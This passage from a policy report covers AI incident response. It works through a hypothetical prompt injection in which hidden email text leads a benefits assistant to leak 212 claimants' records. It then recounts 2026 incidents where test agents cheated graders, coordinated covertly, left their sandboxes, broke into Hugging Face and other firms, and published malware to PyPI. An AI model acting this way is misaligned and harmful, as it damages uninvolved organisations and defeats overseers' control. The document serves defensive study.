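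Saul also found that responders' lists of accounts often leave out machine identities, such as the assistant's own login for the case files, its permission to use caseworkers' mailboxes, and its key for the supplier's model. A team that doesn't know about these might change Mr Reyes's password and leave the assistant working as before.

One of CISA's more advanced suggestions, planting honeytokens, suits AI systems well. Honeytokens are made-up records that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch. If the benefits agency had put a few fictitious claimants in its files and set its mail filter to look for their names, the filter might have stopped the reply on Tuesday.

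### Detection and analysis

On Thursday the agency reports to CISA and starts preserving evidence. CISA's playbook covers these steps well. It also advises responders to contact the users of compromised systems by phone instead of email, to avoid alerting the attacker. This is even more important here because the assistant reads the staff's email.

The analysis is harder. CISA gives responders ten key questions, including which accounts the attacker has compromised, how they control the machines they have entered, and how they have moved through the network. In this case the attacker never logged in, stole no password and installed no software. An analyst can answer the first question (the attack arrived in an email) and the last (the data went out in a reply), but will find very little to answer the ones in between.

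An analyst could easily miss the answer to the question about persistence, meaning how an attacker keeps their access. The email is still in the case file, so the assistant may read the hidden paragraph again whenever a caseworker asks for a summary of that case. If the assistant saves notes between sessions, the instruction could be in those too.

CISA also tells responders to copy the memory and disk of any machine that needs forensic analysis. But the affected agency has no access to the supplier's machines, and a copy of its own server would show software working normally. Responders need a record of which documents were in the model's context when it generated the reply. Without that record, they have to search the raw text of everything the assistant processed that morning, because the hidden paragraph doesn't show on screen.

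Next they have to reproduce the leak. Brennen lists nine topics that an AI incident policy should cover, and a standard procedure for this is one of them. The team should use an isolated copy of the assistant with made-up records, or the test could leak more data. It should also use the model version that was running on Tuesday, which the supplier may have since replaced.

Suppose the copy obeys the email in 4 of 50 runs, or 8%. The attacker sent the same text to 60 other caseworkers, each time from a different address, and the agency has no log of the assistant's actions. It emails claimants at private addresses all day, so outgoing messages to strangers don't stand out. If the assistant read each email once and obeyed at the same rate, the team should expect about five more leaks (60 × 0.08). The chance that there were none is

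0.92⁶⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. Fifty runs give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 2%. Even then, there would be about a 70% chance of at least one more leak. The team should therefore check all 60 mailboxes before telling CISA how many people the incident affected.

The rate may also differ between mailboxes. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a workshop presentation from Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that an AI system's behaviour depends closely on where it runs, its data and its other components. The assistant reads different material for a caseworker with three open cases than for one with 300. If the team had a log of the assistant's actions, it could search for the messages instead of estimating.

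### Containment

CISA tells agencies to consider how much each containment step would harm their work, how long it would take and how it would affect evidence. The same considerations apply to the assistant, but CISA's list of steps, such as closing network ports and changing passwords, is less useful. The agency's realistic options are closer to the following.

| Step | What it stops | Drawback |
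|---|---|---|
| Block the attacker's addresses | More email from, or replies to, those addresses | The attacker can use new ones within minutes |
| Remove the assistant's permission to send | Leaks by email | Caseworkers have to send every reply themselves, and data might still leak through web links |
| Cut off its access to case files | Leaks of stored records | The assistant can use only the message in front of it |
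| Switch it off | Any further leak through the assistant | Claims pile up, and other systems that use its output may fail |

According to Saul, customers tend to improvise at this point, and their attempts at containment can do more damage than the attacker. Stopping an agent partway through a task can corrupt the data it was working on. If the benefits assistant also updates payment records in batches, turning it off in the middle of a batch could leave only some of them updated. Saul recommends that customers work out in advance the containment options for each AI component and their drawbacks, with the technical staff and the managers whose work depends on that component.

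Someone also needs the authority to make the choice. The security chief may have authority to disconnect an infected server, but here the server isn't infected. The head of claims is responsible for the service, the Chief AI Officer may have approved the assistant, and the supplier controls the model. If the agency hasn't decided beforehand who has authority, these people could spend Thursday afternoon discussing it while the assistant keeps reading email. The agency could let the duty officer revoke the assistant's sending permission at any hour, but require the head of claims to approve a full shutdown.

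Brennen's list also includes guidance on whether to watch an attacker or stop them at once. CISA allows teams with advanced skills to divert an attacker into a sandbox (an isolated copy of a system) and observe. Watching the attacker on the benefits agency's live assistant would put more claimants' records at risk. The agency could instead forward the attacker's later emails to a copy of the assistant that has only fictitious claimants' records.

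### Eradication and recovery

CISA's usual remedy is to rebuild affected systems from clean "gold" copies, install patches and reset passwords. That would achieve little here, because a fresh copy of the assistant would follow the instructions in the same email about as often as the old one. The affected agency has to save the email as evidence and then remove it from the mailbox, the case file, the assistant's search index and any notes the assistant has kept.

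The agency may still need a clean model to return to. Suppose it fine-tunes the assistant each week on recent correspondence, and did so on Wednesday, after the attack but before anyone noticed. The attacker's email could then be in the training data. Responders would want last week's version and its settings, with a stored fingerprint to show that nobody has changed the model. If the supplier has since withdrawn the underlying model, they can't restore that version.

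CISA tells agencies to start the vulnerability playbook during eradication if the attacker exploited a particular flaw. No patch will make a language model immune to hidden instructions, so the agency would have to use CISA's fallback measures, which fit the case surprisingly well. The agency could limit the assistant to one case file at a time and require a caseworker to approve every attachment. CISA would class the system as "mitigated", meaning the flaw remains but poses less risk.

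These limits also make the recovery tests easier. An engineer can confirm the rule on attachments by reading the configuration and testing the rule a few times. Showing that the model no longer follows hidden instructions would be much harder.

The newest federal advice covers parts of this work. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October, includes collecting evidence, shutting down unwanted activity and checking containment before an agent resumes work. The benefits agency could adopt these steps, but the three agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and their definition of a control incident excludes anything an attacker directed.

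### After the incident

The agency must send CISA an update and the completed checklist within seven days of resolving the incident. It also reviews what went wrong. CISA wants to see that the agency has eliminated or mitigated the root cause. Because mitigation is enough, the agency can show that the assistant can no longer send 212 records, even if nobody can explain why the model complied in some runs and not in others.

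According to Turri, such explanations are hard to find partly because the fault may have entered at many points, such as a change in the data, a round of retraining, or the response to an earlier incident. The benefits agency might discover that it had widened the assistant's access a month before, after caseworkers complained that the assistant couldn't find related claims. The checklist has a line for the conditions that let the attacker in, but the agency can fill in that line properly only if somebody recorded the change.

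### NIST's planned revision

Before the May workshop, NIST said the results would inform its work under the plan, including updates to existing guidelines. In the opening session, Raunak and Cihon (2026) asked in *AI Incident Management* whether existing guidance was sufficient and whether incidents involving AI differed from other incidents. They planned one set of updates for attacks on AI and separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction.

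The benefits agency's case suggests that the existing guidance needs additions for attacks on AI more than it needs replacing. Reporting, evidence storage, blocking and the final review all worked much as CISA intended. The agency mainly lacked preparation: logs of the model's activity, an inventory of the assistant's accounts, a saved model version, and a decision about who could turn the service off.

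The scope of any update is less clear. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) distinguished incidents in which AI is the target from those in which attackers use it to deceive people, for instance with better phishing emails, or to do more than they otherwise could. Nelson asked which real incidents would justify new guidance, and noted that the current edition doesn't assume that defenders use AI. Instructions for preserving model logs wouldn't help an organisation that has no AI systems of its own.

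On 2 November 2026 NIST announced its report on the workshop, IR 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people took part, and the areas for future work include updating SP 800-61. NIST also intends to explore new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. Other work would cover monitoring and evidence collection, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, of the organisations that deploy their models, and of users. The benefits agency faced several of these problems, since it needed its supplier's logs and old model versions but may have had no agreement entitling it to either.

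NIST's announcement contains no date for the new edition, and the last two came out 13 years apart. Since NIST now leaves detailed steps out of SP 800-61, it may use the update to tell agencies to preserve evidence from AI systems without specifying which logs to keep or for how long. Those instructions would have to go into CISA's playbooks.

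## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents entered outside systems, and the federal guidance that followed

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them. In the cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have described in detail, no attacker was directing the models.

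The models were being tested on how well they could break into computers. Developers run such tests before release to decide what safeguards a model needs. They switch off the usual safeguards during the tests because they would learn little about a model's abilities if it refused to attack. The main protection for everyone outside the test environment is then its isolation.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

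In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a software weakness and retrieve hidden text, known as a flag. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

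Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents started looking for answers on outside services instead of giving up.

Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating. They found material about the test online and inferred from it that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

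OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but both restrictions failed. The agents used a shared software service inside the test environment as a message board. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

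Staff also had earlier chances to notice, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders trace odd network activity to ExploitGym and find the message board. On-call staff advise that the test can continue |
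| 5 July | Responders investigate an outage that the agents have caused. They take the shared service offline and save its storage before bringing up a rebuilt version |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests. Agents are back on the internet the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, which its own staff and software have detected and stopped |
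| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a new alert and starts stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |

Responders therefore knew about the message board two weeks before any agent entered Hugging Face. The leaders handling the July outage either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. OpenAI's monitoring had gaps, but the more basic failure was that the information did not reach people who could act on it.

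The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI said it would notify the owners. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. By late August it was calling their behaviour misaligned and the incident a "warning shot", and it accepted that some early signals should have led to a faster response. Some agents declined to join in after reading the message board, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning.

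Another pre-release OpenAI model escaped that summer. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that, a day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI said it had paused the model after it left its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by 24 July.

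The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told them in the prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments, run by an outside firm called Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

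In September, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of these incidents and disclosed a fourth.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and took user data | Its reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but it carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software on PyPI, a public site for Python programs, then entered a security company's systems | Its reasoning kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
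| An internal research model | Entered the systems of a company unconnected with the exercise | It stopped once its reasoning concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has made only a preliminary assessment |

The malicious software was on PyPI for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's automated defences removed it.

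Nobody seems to have noticed the incidents when they happened. The earliest of the three disclosed in July dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting records for an outside reviewer.

Such cases are easy to miss because they are rare. The July review covered 141,006 test runs and found six that led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. A spot check of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records, after the fact.

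Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no further cases as severe as these four. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or thousands of escapes may have occurred across the industry that summer. Both accounts could be true, because a model can leave its test environment without breaking into anything, and Anthropic could search only its own records.

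The company also changed its mind about the cause. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had been given false information about where they were. For the September assessment, investigators re-ran the models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 kept attacking when investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped on its own according to the July account, continued its attack in most of the re-runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

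Anthropic concluded that the models had shown "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and "recklessness", pursuing a task despite possible harm. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, but still found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or hidden what they did.

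In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. This is an improvement, but still a high rate for actions that could damage someone else's systems.

Better isolation would have prevented these four incidents, but it would not prevent every similar one. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

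Meta and Google have confirmed incidents too. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, agents entered other people's computers because they could not complete their assigned task and looked for another way to do it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved before running it. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may be false.

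### What the government did, and which channels the companies used

Neither OpenAI's August post nor Anthropic's July post mentions telling a federal agency. Either company may have done so privately, and agencies may have responded without announcing it. According to the companies' accounts, information mostly reached other people through channels outside the White House's plan.

The plan's proposed AI-ISAC had not publicly launched, and CISA's playbook for reporting AI incidents is voluntary. The federal incident response playbooks imposed no duties on a private company like Hugging Face and offered it no particular help.

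One existing channel, vulnerability disclosure, did work. OpenAI told JFrog, the developer of the shared service, about the flaws its agents had exploited, and one of those flaws later received a CVE number. But another AI developer would not learn from that CVE entry that agents under test might start cooperating and attack outside companies.

That warning spread through public announcements. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and in turn urged other developers to search their records. OpenAI also presented its findings at Black Hat, a computer security conference. When Anthropic found the malicious software, it sent the technical details directly to the PyPI team.

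An AI-ISAC might have spread the warning sooner, since OpenAI staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May and a confidential report is easier to make than a public one. But someone at OpenAI would first have had to recognise that the activity was worth reporting. On 27 June the on-call staff had the evidence but didn't think it justified stopping a test.

The president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, testified to Congress in early October. One bill would create a federal body to investigate such hacks. The clearest response from federal agencies was the joint guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued on 16 October, 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

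### The ten practices

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they say it may also suit organisations that use such agents. In a press release, NSA (2026) encouraged every organisation that uses the technology to adopt the practices, especially those defending the networks of the military and defence contractors.

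All ten practices are voluntary. The agencies group them into five stages.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place<br>2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check the monitors and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
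| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify the government<br>10. Share information publicly |

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes that the practices align with established cybersecurity guidance such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. They include reporting as a separate stage, although it is not one of the framework's six functions.

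The technical controls in the first practice limit what agents can reach, on the assumption that agents will often find any weakness in their surroundings. The agencies also tell developers to give agents clear instructions about the scope of their task. Anthropic's prompts lacked such instructions.

#### Drills and severity scores

The second practice covers much of what went wrong at OpenAI between May and July. The agencies advise companies to define control incidents and near misses in advance, and to give each event a severity score. A control incident, in their terms, is a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaches its operator's limits. With such criteria, OpenAI's on-call staff might have called someone senior on 27 June about the combination of a message board and odd network activity.

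However, the agencies list severity scores among their areas for future work. For now each company has to devise its own scale, so one might call an incident moderate that another would call severe, and outsiders will find it hard to compare the companies' reports.

The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting. A company could base one on the events of 27 June. The organiser would give the on-call engineer an alert about odd network traffic and, ten minutes later, a page of messages between agents. The engineer would have to find out whether the agents had reached the internet, decide whether to stop the test, and save the records before anyone rebuilt a server. Partway through, the organiser could announce that an outside company had reported a break-in. The team would have to work out whether its own agents were responsible, whom to call and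 what to say.

A drill like this might reveal that the engineer has no authority to stop a test, which is cheap to fix beforehand.

#### Stopping and restarting

Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to have "shut down policies" and want senior executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks.

Executive approval makes more sense for restarting a test than for stopping one. Stopping a test unnecessarily wastes some computing time and delays the research, but the agents keep running while an engineer waits for permission to stop them. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters in the five and a half hours between the alert and OpenAI's first steps to stop the test.

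OpenAI has since set a 30-minute limit for the most severe alerts. If responders cannot show in that time that an alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The company is also building a system that would end a test if nobody answered the alert.

Restarting calls for more caution, because whoever approves it needs to know what happened. Before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, staff had rebuilt the shared service and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. An executive who asked only whether the outage was over would have been told that it was. Asking whether the agents could still communicate and get online would have been more useful, but the leaders handling the outage did not know that the agents had been doing either.

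#### Evidence and outside reviewers

Anthropic could find a January incident in August because it had kept the records of its tests. But its first search missed some of those records, and its first reading of the ones it found was too generous to the models. OpenAI saved the storage of its compromised service on 5 July but did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages until after the break-in at Hugging Face. Companies that follow the fifth practice will therefore need people with enough time and expertise to study the evidence, as well as somewhere to store it.

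The fourth practice, checking the monitors, matters because a model's reasoning can mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic tested one of its newer monitors on the records of the incidents, it missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic reports that its separate live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, catch this behaviour reliably.

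Johnson reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress that AI companies now rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone.

They also recommend working with independent auditors. Anthropic gave METR access to its records and staff for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI had METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, study its models' behaviour. Critics cited by Johnson object that the companies depend too heavily on a few little-known organisations and ask why they don't use established security firms. OpenAI also hired one such firm, CrowdStrike. A security firm can trace which servers an agent entered, but explaining why the agent kept going takes experience with AI models.

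#### Telling victims, the government and the public

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents the same day it linked them to the break-in, but Hugging Face had already been responding to the intrusion for days. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on a Friday and told the affected organisations the following Monday. One break-in that began in April went unnoticed for roughly three months, a delay that mattered more than the time taken to notify those affected.

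The agencies' advice on preparation includes a channel for outsiders to report incidents to the developer, which could shorten such delays. A company that finds an intruder in its network may have evidence pointing to an AI developer long before the developer suspects anything, and a known contact would let the company ask. During its own investigation, for instance, Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

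Telling the government could also help connect incidents at different companies. Anthropic's incidents went back to January and OpenAI's agents were misbehaving by May, but each company knew only about its own tests. An agency that received reports from both could have seen a pattern, provided the companies had first recognised the incidents themselves. Reporting is voluntary, however, so a developer worried about lawsuits or bad publicity can skip it.

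Publishing an incident report quickly warns other companies sooner but may introduce errors. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, which promised a technical report but gave no date. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) described a 23-page report from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's report followed four weeks later. Anthropic published within a week of finding its incidents and later withdrew its main conclusion about the cause.

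Anthropic's approach was probably better for other developers, because they could check their own test environments in August without knowing whether Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation. But a company that publishes early needs to say which findings are provisional and correct any errors as openly as it announced the findings.

### What the guidance offers victims

The main public objection to the guidance is that it neglects the organisations that agents attack. In a TechRadar opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves these organisations "dangerously exposed". Parnes has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Mitiga, which helps organisations respond to attacks on their cloud systems.

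The objection has some force, because most of the ten practices concern what developers do with their own agents, staff and records. Two of Anthropic's victims didn't know anything had happened until Anthropic told them. A victim also can't switch off the agent or read its reasoning, and may not know whether it is facing a criminal or a test gone wrong.

In the agencies' defence, developers are the ones who can prevent these incidents. A developer that properly seals its test environment protects every potential victim, including those with no security staff. The guidance also offers victims some help through the reporting channel and the practice on coordinating with affected parties.

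Victims can also use existing advice, because to them the event is an intrusion like any other. The December 2024 draft of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan (CISA, 2024) makes the affected organisation's own response one of four lines of effort. But the draft describes how government and industry should work together, and CISA says it is not a step-by-step manual.

More specific help has come from outside government. SANS, which sells security training, published nine questions for organisations that might face an attack by an AI agent. It drew them from a four-day attack in which the defenders' software raised alerts but rated none as serious. SANS argues that many alarm systems look for one dramatic event, whereas an agent may make many small moves that each look harmless. It recommends learning what an organisation's own automated software normally does, so that unfamiliar software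 stands out, and planting decoys, which an agent issuing thousands of commands is likely to touch.

The lawyer Hengesbaugh (2026) wrote in *Thought for the week* in October that few organisations had updated their response plans for AI incidents, and pointed readers to a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group.

This advice cannot replace what the developer knows. After an attack by a person, the victim has to reconstruct events from its own logs, but when an agent under test is responsible, the developer may have a record of every command and the agent's written reasoning. From that record, a victim could learn which files the agent copied, where it put them and which passwords it obtained. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with organisations that their models had attacked, but a less cooperative developer could refuse. A short federal checklist of what to request would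 help victims get the most from a cooperative developer, but it would not oblige any developer to answer.

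## Whether the plan covers failures with no attacker

The October 2026 guidance concerns AI agents that cause trouble with no attacker directing them. It is less clear whether the White House meant the incident response section of its July 2025 plan to cover such events. The plan isn't law, so a court is unlikely to decide what it covers. But the agencies carrying it out have limited staff, so an official who thinks the section is only about attacks will probably spend no time on a benefits system that invents facts about claimants.

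### Two readings

The plan can be read broadly to cover any AI failure that endangers an important service. Its incident response section calls for planning to keep the damage small "if systems fail", and a system can fail without anyone attacking it. The White House also cited the "proliferation of AI technologies" as a reason for the planning. Wider use of AI will probably mean more breakdowns, even if attackers do nothing new.

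Phrases elsewhere in the plan support this interpretation. The secure-by-design section calls for protection against "spurious or malicious inputs", and a reading from a broken sensor is spurious without being malicious. The critical infrastructure section calls for systems that detect "performance shifts" and warn of malicious activity, as if these were separate tasks. In the introduction, the White House promises to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing AI "as well as monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks".

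On a narrow reading, all of this is about cybersecurity. The sentence on performance shifts directly follows a warning about "adversarial threats", and the one on spurious inputs follows a mention of data poisoning and privacy attacks. Lawyers often interpret a vague word by the words around it, which would make a "spurious" input one that somebody has faked. But they also try to avoid interpretations that make a word redundant, as "spurious" would be if every spurious input were malicious.

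The list of actions is better evidence for the narrow reading. One action amends playbooks with "Cybersecurity" in their title and requires the heads of computer security to consult other officials. Another encourages agencies to share information about vulnerabilities under a cybersecurity order. Neither would do much to help an agency restore payments it had wrongly stopped, or run a water plant by hand. NIST's action is broader because it covers standards and response frameworks, involves the AI industry as well as the cybersecurity industry, and isn't limited to attacks.

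The White House's stated purpose therefore seems to cover failures with no attacker, but only the NIST action gives an agency a clear way to work on them.

NIST has treated the plan as covering failures with no attacker. Raunak and Cihon opened the May 2026 workshop by quoting the plan's incident response section and NIST's action under it, then presented misuse and malfunction as one of two areas of work. In November, NIST described the workshop report as a response to the plan and said it covered "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions" as well as attacks. This shows how one agency understands its instructions, but NIST can't widen CISA's playbooks, which have their own rule about what they cover.

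### How responders define an incident

During an incident, the plan's wording matters less than how the responders' procedure defines an incident. These definitions differ a good deal. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which covers a roundtable on AI incidents, lists "inconsistent and unclear" definitions first among its insights.

#### Federal law

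Section 3552 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code defines an incident as an event that meets either of two tests, both of which NIST, NSA and CISA quote in their October guidance. An event meets the endangerment test if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority," the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or of an information system. It meets the violation test if it breaks, or is about to break, the law, security policies or procedures, or an organisation's rules on acceptable use of its computers.

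Neither test mentions an attacker or intent to harm, so an employee who violates a security procedure by emailing an unencrypted file of medical records has caused an incident, even if it was an accident.

The phrase "without lawful authority" is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody with authority approved the event, in which case a flood in a server room would qualify as an incident. It could also mean that someone acted without authority, so an incident would need an actor, though not necessarily a malicious one.

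An AI agent fits either meaning fairly well. If its owner allowed it to read one database and it logs in to another, it has exceeded the authority the owner gave it. NIST, NSA and CISA evidently agree, because they note that an agent could cause a cybersecurity incident by compromising someone else's system "without authorization or direction". This is fairly good evidence of how the government would read the law, although it comes from a footnote in voluntary guidance.

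A model that gets worse as conditions change is harder to fit under the definition of an incident. When the drought altered the river's chemistry in the earlier example, the harm was to the water. Nobody tampered with the data or the model, no secrets got out, and the software kept running. A dangerous dose of chlorine might well breach drinking water rules, so it could count as an incident if the violation test is read literally. But that reading would also make a federal driver's speeding a cybersecurity incident, so "law" presumably means law about information security.

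#### CISA's playbooks

The AI collaboration playbook of January 2025, which companies can use to report incidents to CISA, adapts the endangerment test to AI. In the version Raunak and Cihon quote, the event must, "without lawful authority", endanger the AI system, another system that depends on it or that it built, or data held on any of these. This definition has no violation test. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer may not qualify, because the danger has to be to the AI system or something connected with it.

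An earlier definition would have suited malfunctions better. The one used in CISA's June 2024 exercise, as quoted by SecurityWeek, did not include the phrase about lawful authority. It required an event serious enough to disrupt the AI system's behaviour and need intervention, which could describe a model that malfunctions on its own. Whoever added the phrase may only have been copying the statute, but it makes accidents harder to include.

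CISA's 2021 playbook for federal agencies has the strictest rule. It applies only to "confirmed malicious cyber activity" for which the agency has declared a major incident or can't yet reasonably rule one out. CISA's examples of excluded events include those "believed to result from unintentional behavior only".

Under a strict reading of the rule, an agency should wait to use the playbook until it knows someone has attacked it, but it doesn't need to know how serious the attack is. In practice, responders may start sooner, because the playbook's list of possible triggers includes activity that is "potentially malicious or otherwise unauthorized".

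CISA also lists unintentional events among those that do not seem to have the potential to become major incidents. This may be a reasonable rule of thumb when an employee saves a classified file in the wrong place, but it is a poor one for a system that sets chlorine doses or helps decide who receives benefits, because such a system can do major harm by accident.

#### NIST's two categories

In May 2026, NIST covered failures with no attacker. Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories, and NIST could still change the working definitions of both.

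An "AI cybersecurity incident" is an attack on an AI system's security. NIST took the definition from the collaboration playbook and gave prompt injection, data poisoning and model theft as examples.

An "AI-induced incident" is one in which the "development, use, or malfunction" of an AI system causes harm. Examples of malfunction include invented facts, failures in critical infrastructure, flattery that encourages a user's delusions, and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted.

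NIST also put misuse in this category, such as a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which draws on reports in the AI Incident Database, instead groups misuse with attacks on AI systems as intentional harm and lists AI failures under unintentional harm.

Responders have some reason to prefer CSET's grouping, because someone who misuses a model may come back under another name, and the police may want the evidence. When a benefits system malfunctions, there is usually no one trying to avoid detection. NIST's grouping is based on whether anyone has broken the security of the AI itself, which helps a security team decide whether to look for a compromised model.

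NIST's working definition of an AI-induced incident also requires harm to have happened. If an operator notices the wrong chlorine dose before any water leaves the plant, no incident has yet occurred under this definition. Federal law, by contrast, counts imminent danger as an incident. Brennen's guidebook for In-Q-Tel, which covers both attacks and accidents, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes "immediate or potential harm to people or property".

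#### Control incidents

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA introduced a narrower term, "control incident." It covers actions by an agent that breach its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so it excludes the results of prompt injection and deliberately planted backdoors. The limits can be stated or implied, and the operator may have set them to define the task or to keep the agent under human oversight.

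They define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or information. One event can be both. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network unprompted, the agent's owner has a control incident and the other company has a cybersecurity incident.

A control incident also need not involve breaking into computers. The agencies' examples include an agent making unauthorised payments, contacting outsiders without permission, or moving machinery in ways its operator did not allow. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

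### Five cases

The table below applies these definitions to five invented cases, all set at civilian federal agencies so that CISA's 2021 playbook could in principle apply.

- **Prompt injection.** The benefits agency's assistant obeys text hidden in an email and sends an attacker the records of 212 people.
- **Overreach.** The agency tells an agent to clear a backlog of claims. In an old file the agent finds a login for the tax agency's database, and uses it to check claimants' incomes. Nobody told it to, and its limits forbade it.
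- **Invented fact.** A system that summarises claims for caseworkers reports that Mrs Okafor has a second job. Nothing in her file supports this, but a caseworker believes it and stops her payments.
- **Drift.** The drought affects a water plant that the government runs in a national park, and the dosing model sets a dangerous dose.
- **Misuse.** A criminal asks a commercial chatbot for a polite reminder about a payroll form, and the chatbot writes a good one. The criminal uses it to trick three caseworkers into giving away their passwords.

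| Case | Federal law | Collaboration playbook, 2025 | CISA's agency playbook, 2021 | NIST's categories, May 2026 | Control incident, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff confirm the attack and can't rule out a major incident | AI cybersecurity incident | No, because an attacker directed the assistant |
| Overreach | Yes | Doubtful, because the harm is to another agency's system | No, though the tax agency may take it for an attack | AI-induced incident | Yes, if significant |
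| Invented fact | Only if the system improperly changed a record or broke a security rule | Probably not | No | AI-induced incident | Probably not |
| Drift | Probably not | Probably not | No | AI-induced incident | No, because the model did its assigned task |
| Misuse | Yes, as a theft of passwords | No | Yes, if staff can't rule out a major incident | AI-induced incident | No, because a person directed the chatbot |

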